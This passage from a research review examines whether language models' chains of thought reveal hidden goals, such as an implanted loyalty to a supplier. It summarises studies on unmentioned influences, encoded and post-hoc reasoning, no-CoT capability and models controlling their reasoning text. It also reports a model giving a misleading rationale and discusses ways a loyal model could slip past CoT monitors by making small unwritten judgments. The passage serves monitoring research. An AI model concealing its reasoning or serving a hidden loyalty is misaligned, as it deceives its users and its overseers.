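Bürger and colleagues used harmless tasks to look for undisclosed influences at the lower levels. In one, Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid conditions from patient records with 22 details each. The researchers sampled at least 1,000 chains of thought with a given detail in the record and as many without it, and compared how often the model reached the right diagnosis. If it was right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without, for instance, at least a fifth of its correct answers with the detail must have depended on that detail. The researchers counted cases as requiring reasoning only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer immediately.

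In those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason. The model could not have chosen the diagnosis first and made up the reasoning afterwards, because it could not reach the diagnosis without reasoning.

The researchers then tested whether the details affected the answer directly rather than through the reasoning. They took reasoning written without the detail, kept it fixed, and added the detail to the record at the point where the model had reached an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention the details.

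This weakens the case that a model's reasoning will reveal its goal whenever the answer depends on that reasoning. A loyalty could slant each step of an analysis in the same direction, and so change the answer, without any sentence mentioning the supplier's interests. But the study used harmless influences and models of at most 31 billion weights, and a detail that only tips close calls may not be worth mentioning. Bürger and colleagues expect the reasoning to become revealing at level 3, once the goal requires enough consecutive passes, but they did not test that level.

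### Removing, rewording and replacing the reasoning

Editing the chain of thought can show whether the answer depends on it. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) uses three such edits to distinguish three faults.

In post-hoc reasoning, the model reaches its answer before the chain of thought or early in it, and the rest of the text justifies that answer. In internalised reasoning, the model uses the forward passes it makes while writing for computation that the words don't express. In encoded reasoning, the words express the computation, but in a private code that an ordinary reader would miss.

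The table gives the expected effect of each change on the probability of the model's original answer.

| Type of reasoning | Remove it | Reword it, keeping the meaning | Replace it with reasoning about something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Post-hoc | Little change | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Internalised | Falls | Little change | Little change |
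| Encoded | Falls | Falls | Falls |

To see how the removal test works, suppose the loyal model recommends its supplier with a probability of 90% after reasoning and 88% when told not to reason. Liu and colleagues calculate a score of (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the negative logarithm of the probability without reasoning and *b* is the negative logarithm of the probability with it. Here *a* is 0.128 and *b* is 0.105, so the score is about 0.10, and the model hardly needs its reasoning to favour the supplier. If the probability without reasoning had been 20%, the score would have been 0.88.

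The score can mislead when the original answer's probability is close to 100%. A fall from 99% to 90% scores 0.83, while a fall from 50% to 10% scores only 0.54, so the score is best read alongside the probabilities. Liu and colleagues partly deal with this by comparing each model's scores with those of a healthy version of the same model.

To check the tests, the researchers trained versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think to have each fault on three kinds of puzzle. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, solved fewer than 20% of these puzzles without reasoning and more than 90% with it. Each test identified the fault it was meant to detect, though the signal from rewording faded with further training on one kind of puzzle. The version trained to reason post hoc was an easy case because its prompt contained the correct answer, which it could repeat. An implanted goal would instead be in the model's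 weights, and might compete with other considerations in influencing the answer.

Removing the reasoning also puts a reasoning model in an unfamiliar situation, so its answers may change for that reason alone. A "healthy" score doesn't mean the reasoning is fair, since a model whose slanted argument produced its recommendation would pass all three tests. To learn whether fair reasoning would erode the loyalty, researchers would have to swap in a chain of thought that favours the rival and see whether the recommendation follows it.

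### Resampling the reasoning

Another approach leaves the model's own reasoning intact and samples it many times. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) used this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* to study how four open reasoning models decide whether to refuse a harmful request. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they had a model write five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

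If the answers vary from one chain of thought to another but hardly at all after the same chain, the chain determines the outcome. The researchers found this pattern on many prompts in all four models. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation among answers that followed the same chain was only 0.003, so the chain almost completely determined whether the model would refuse. Models don't strictly need reasoning to refuse, since ordinary chat models do so without writing any, but reasoning can still affect the decision.

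To find where in the chain the outcome was settled, the researchers cut chains off after each sentence and let the model continue ten times from each point. They used 32 prompts per model on which the outcome clearly depended on the chain. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. On one prompt, the average score was 0.98 when the opening presented the harmful question as something the model itself was trying to figure out, and 0 when it said someone else was asking. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a second model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so both may have inherited this pattern from it.

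The decision formed more gradually over the chain of thought in GPT-OSS-20B than in the distilled models. OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about written safety rules, and the distilled models' developers had not documented similar training. This might explain the difference, but the comparison covers only one model of each kind.

How much a model's reasoning can affect a goal depends on when the model makes its decision. If the first sentence settles whether the loyal model will favour its supplier, a long comparison afterwards can't weaken the loyalty, though the model can still use it to rationalise the choice. If the decision forms gradually, a fact that comes up halfway could change it.

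Resampling cannot show whether the reasoning affects the behaviour when a goal is strong enough to produce the same answer every time. If a model always recommends the supplier it is loyal to, its answer doesn't vary between chains, whether the loyalty determines the answer before the reasoning starts or the reasoning always reaches the same conclusion. Yamaguchi and colleagues make the same point about prompts that a model always refuses. In these cases, researchers have to remove or replace the reasoning.

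### What models can do without writing it down

The necessity argument depends on a limit to how much reasoning models can do without writing it down, and that limit has been rising. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, had models answer arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.2 solved 23% of them and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%.

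They also tested whether a model could follow a second, hidden rule while doing multiplication. The system prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 to answer "N/A" whenever the correct product met a certain condition. The easiest condition was that the product was odd, and the model obeyed it in 33.5% of the cases where the rule applied. This rose to 44.5% when they placed a row of counting numbers before the answer, which gave the model more forward passes but no information about the problem. With two harder conditions, based on remainders after division by 3 and 7, it obeyed in at most 10% and 1.2% of cases respectively.

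Even the easy result is weaker than it looks. A product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so the model could have applied the rule by checking two final digits. It still missed most cases, which suggests that pursuing a second objective was difficult in itself. The rule was also in the prompt, whereas training can teach a model a rule directly. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, November 2026) reported training a model to follow a hidden multi-step rule that its written reasoning did not show.

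Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports tests on 43 benchmarks in which models had to answer without a chain of thought. A model's time horizon is how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's time horizon was about 3 minutes, and the researchers' median forecast was that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

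OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed that mark in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the same team, estimates that its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks used. To compensate for the lack of hard tasks, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on them. Without these, the estimate was 2.5 hours.

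A horizon of 20 minutes also does not mean that the model can reliably do 20 minutes of any kind of thinking. When the required success rate was raised from 50% to 80%, the horizon fell to about a minute and a half. Astra answered every question correctly in a test that required following a chain of up to ten lookups, but solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles. The model would therefore be unreliable at pursuing an implanted goal that required it to get several judgments right without writing them down.

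### Control over the chain of thought

A model could also write reasoning that has nothing to do with its answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested how well 13 models could control their written reasoning when asked. The researchers paired benchmark questions with instructions about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models followed the instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often noted in the chain that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

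Larger models had more control over their written reasoning, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in one small open model during reinforcement learning. OpenAI took these results as a sign that current models would struggle to disguise their reasoning, but warned that this might not last.

Models' poor control over their written reasoning lasted about six months. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 60.9% of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of chains of that length, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then gave the correct answer. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, whereas earlier models' control had decreased. OpenAI doesn't know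 why, but found that the increase was correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning.

These tests measure whether a model obeys odd instructions, which is different from concealing a goal. OpenAI also found that Astra doesn't seem able to hide its reasoning when a task requires reasoning. The desk example fits this finding, since recalling a fact takes little or no written reasoning. The chain of thought in that example was irrelevant to the answer, so removing it would probably have had no effect.

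Astra's chains of thought also revealed less when nobody asked it to control them. Most of the drop came from shorter chains, many of them empty or nearly empty. In one test with health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. Its final answers mentioned the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so someone reading only the chain would have missed this. In Young's experiments with hints, by contrast, the chains disclosed far more than the answers did.

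### What to expect from more capable models

The necessity argument leads to two opposing predictions. The first is that a more capable model needs less written reasoning for any given goal. Suppose deciding how to favour the supplier in a particular request would take a person ten minutes. GPT-5.5 would probably have to write something down to do it well, while Astra might not need to. The same loyalty would then be less visible in the chain of thought and less open to influence from any fair-minded reasoning there.

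This could happen without any change in how models are built. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a version of the depth measure that ordinary later training can't alter, and predicts that it will grow slowly as standard transformers get larger. The Gemma figures fit this prediction, with 27 times as many weights bringing only 2.6 times the depth. But the measure gives only an upper limit, and models can get closer to it by using their depth better. Astra's gains over GPT-5.5 look more like better use of depth than a higher limit, although OpenAI has not published enough about the model to be sure. Designs that reason in internal states instead of words could raise the limit substantially.

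The second prediction is that attackers can give more capable models more demanding goals. A weak model can be loyal only in simple ways, such as praising a product, while a stronger one might look after its principal's interests across a long project, adjusting to events and avoiding suspicion. Such planning could take a person days, far beyond any current estimate of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. A model would still need its chain of thought to pursue such goals, and reasoning about its loyalty at length would give it more chances to reveal that loyalty or decide against acting on it.

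Which prediction matters more depends on whether the goals' difficulty grows faster than models' capacity for unwritten reasoning. One reader of the Astra estimate thought that even four minutes of hidden planning is enough to pick out harmless-looking actions that serve another aim, and that a model could repeat this any number of times. Another replied that an hour is still too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitoring, provided AI companies are competent.

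The first reader's point about repetition matters a lot for secret loyalties. A model working on a long task could split a plan into small judgments, each simple enough to make without written reasoning. It would still have to carry the plan from one judgment to the next, and in a standard transformer the record of earlier steps is mostly text that a monitor can read. But some loyalties need no plan. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and a model that slightly favoured one supplier in thousands of separate purchases could do a great deal of damage without facing a decision hard enough to need written reasoning.
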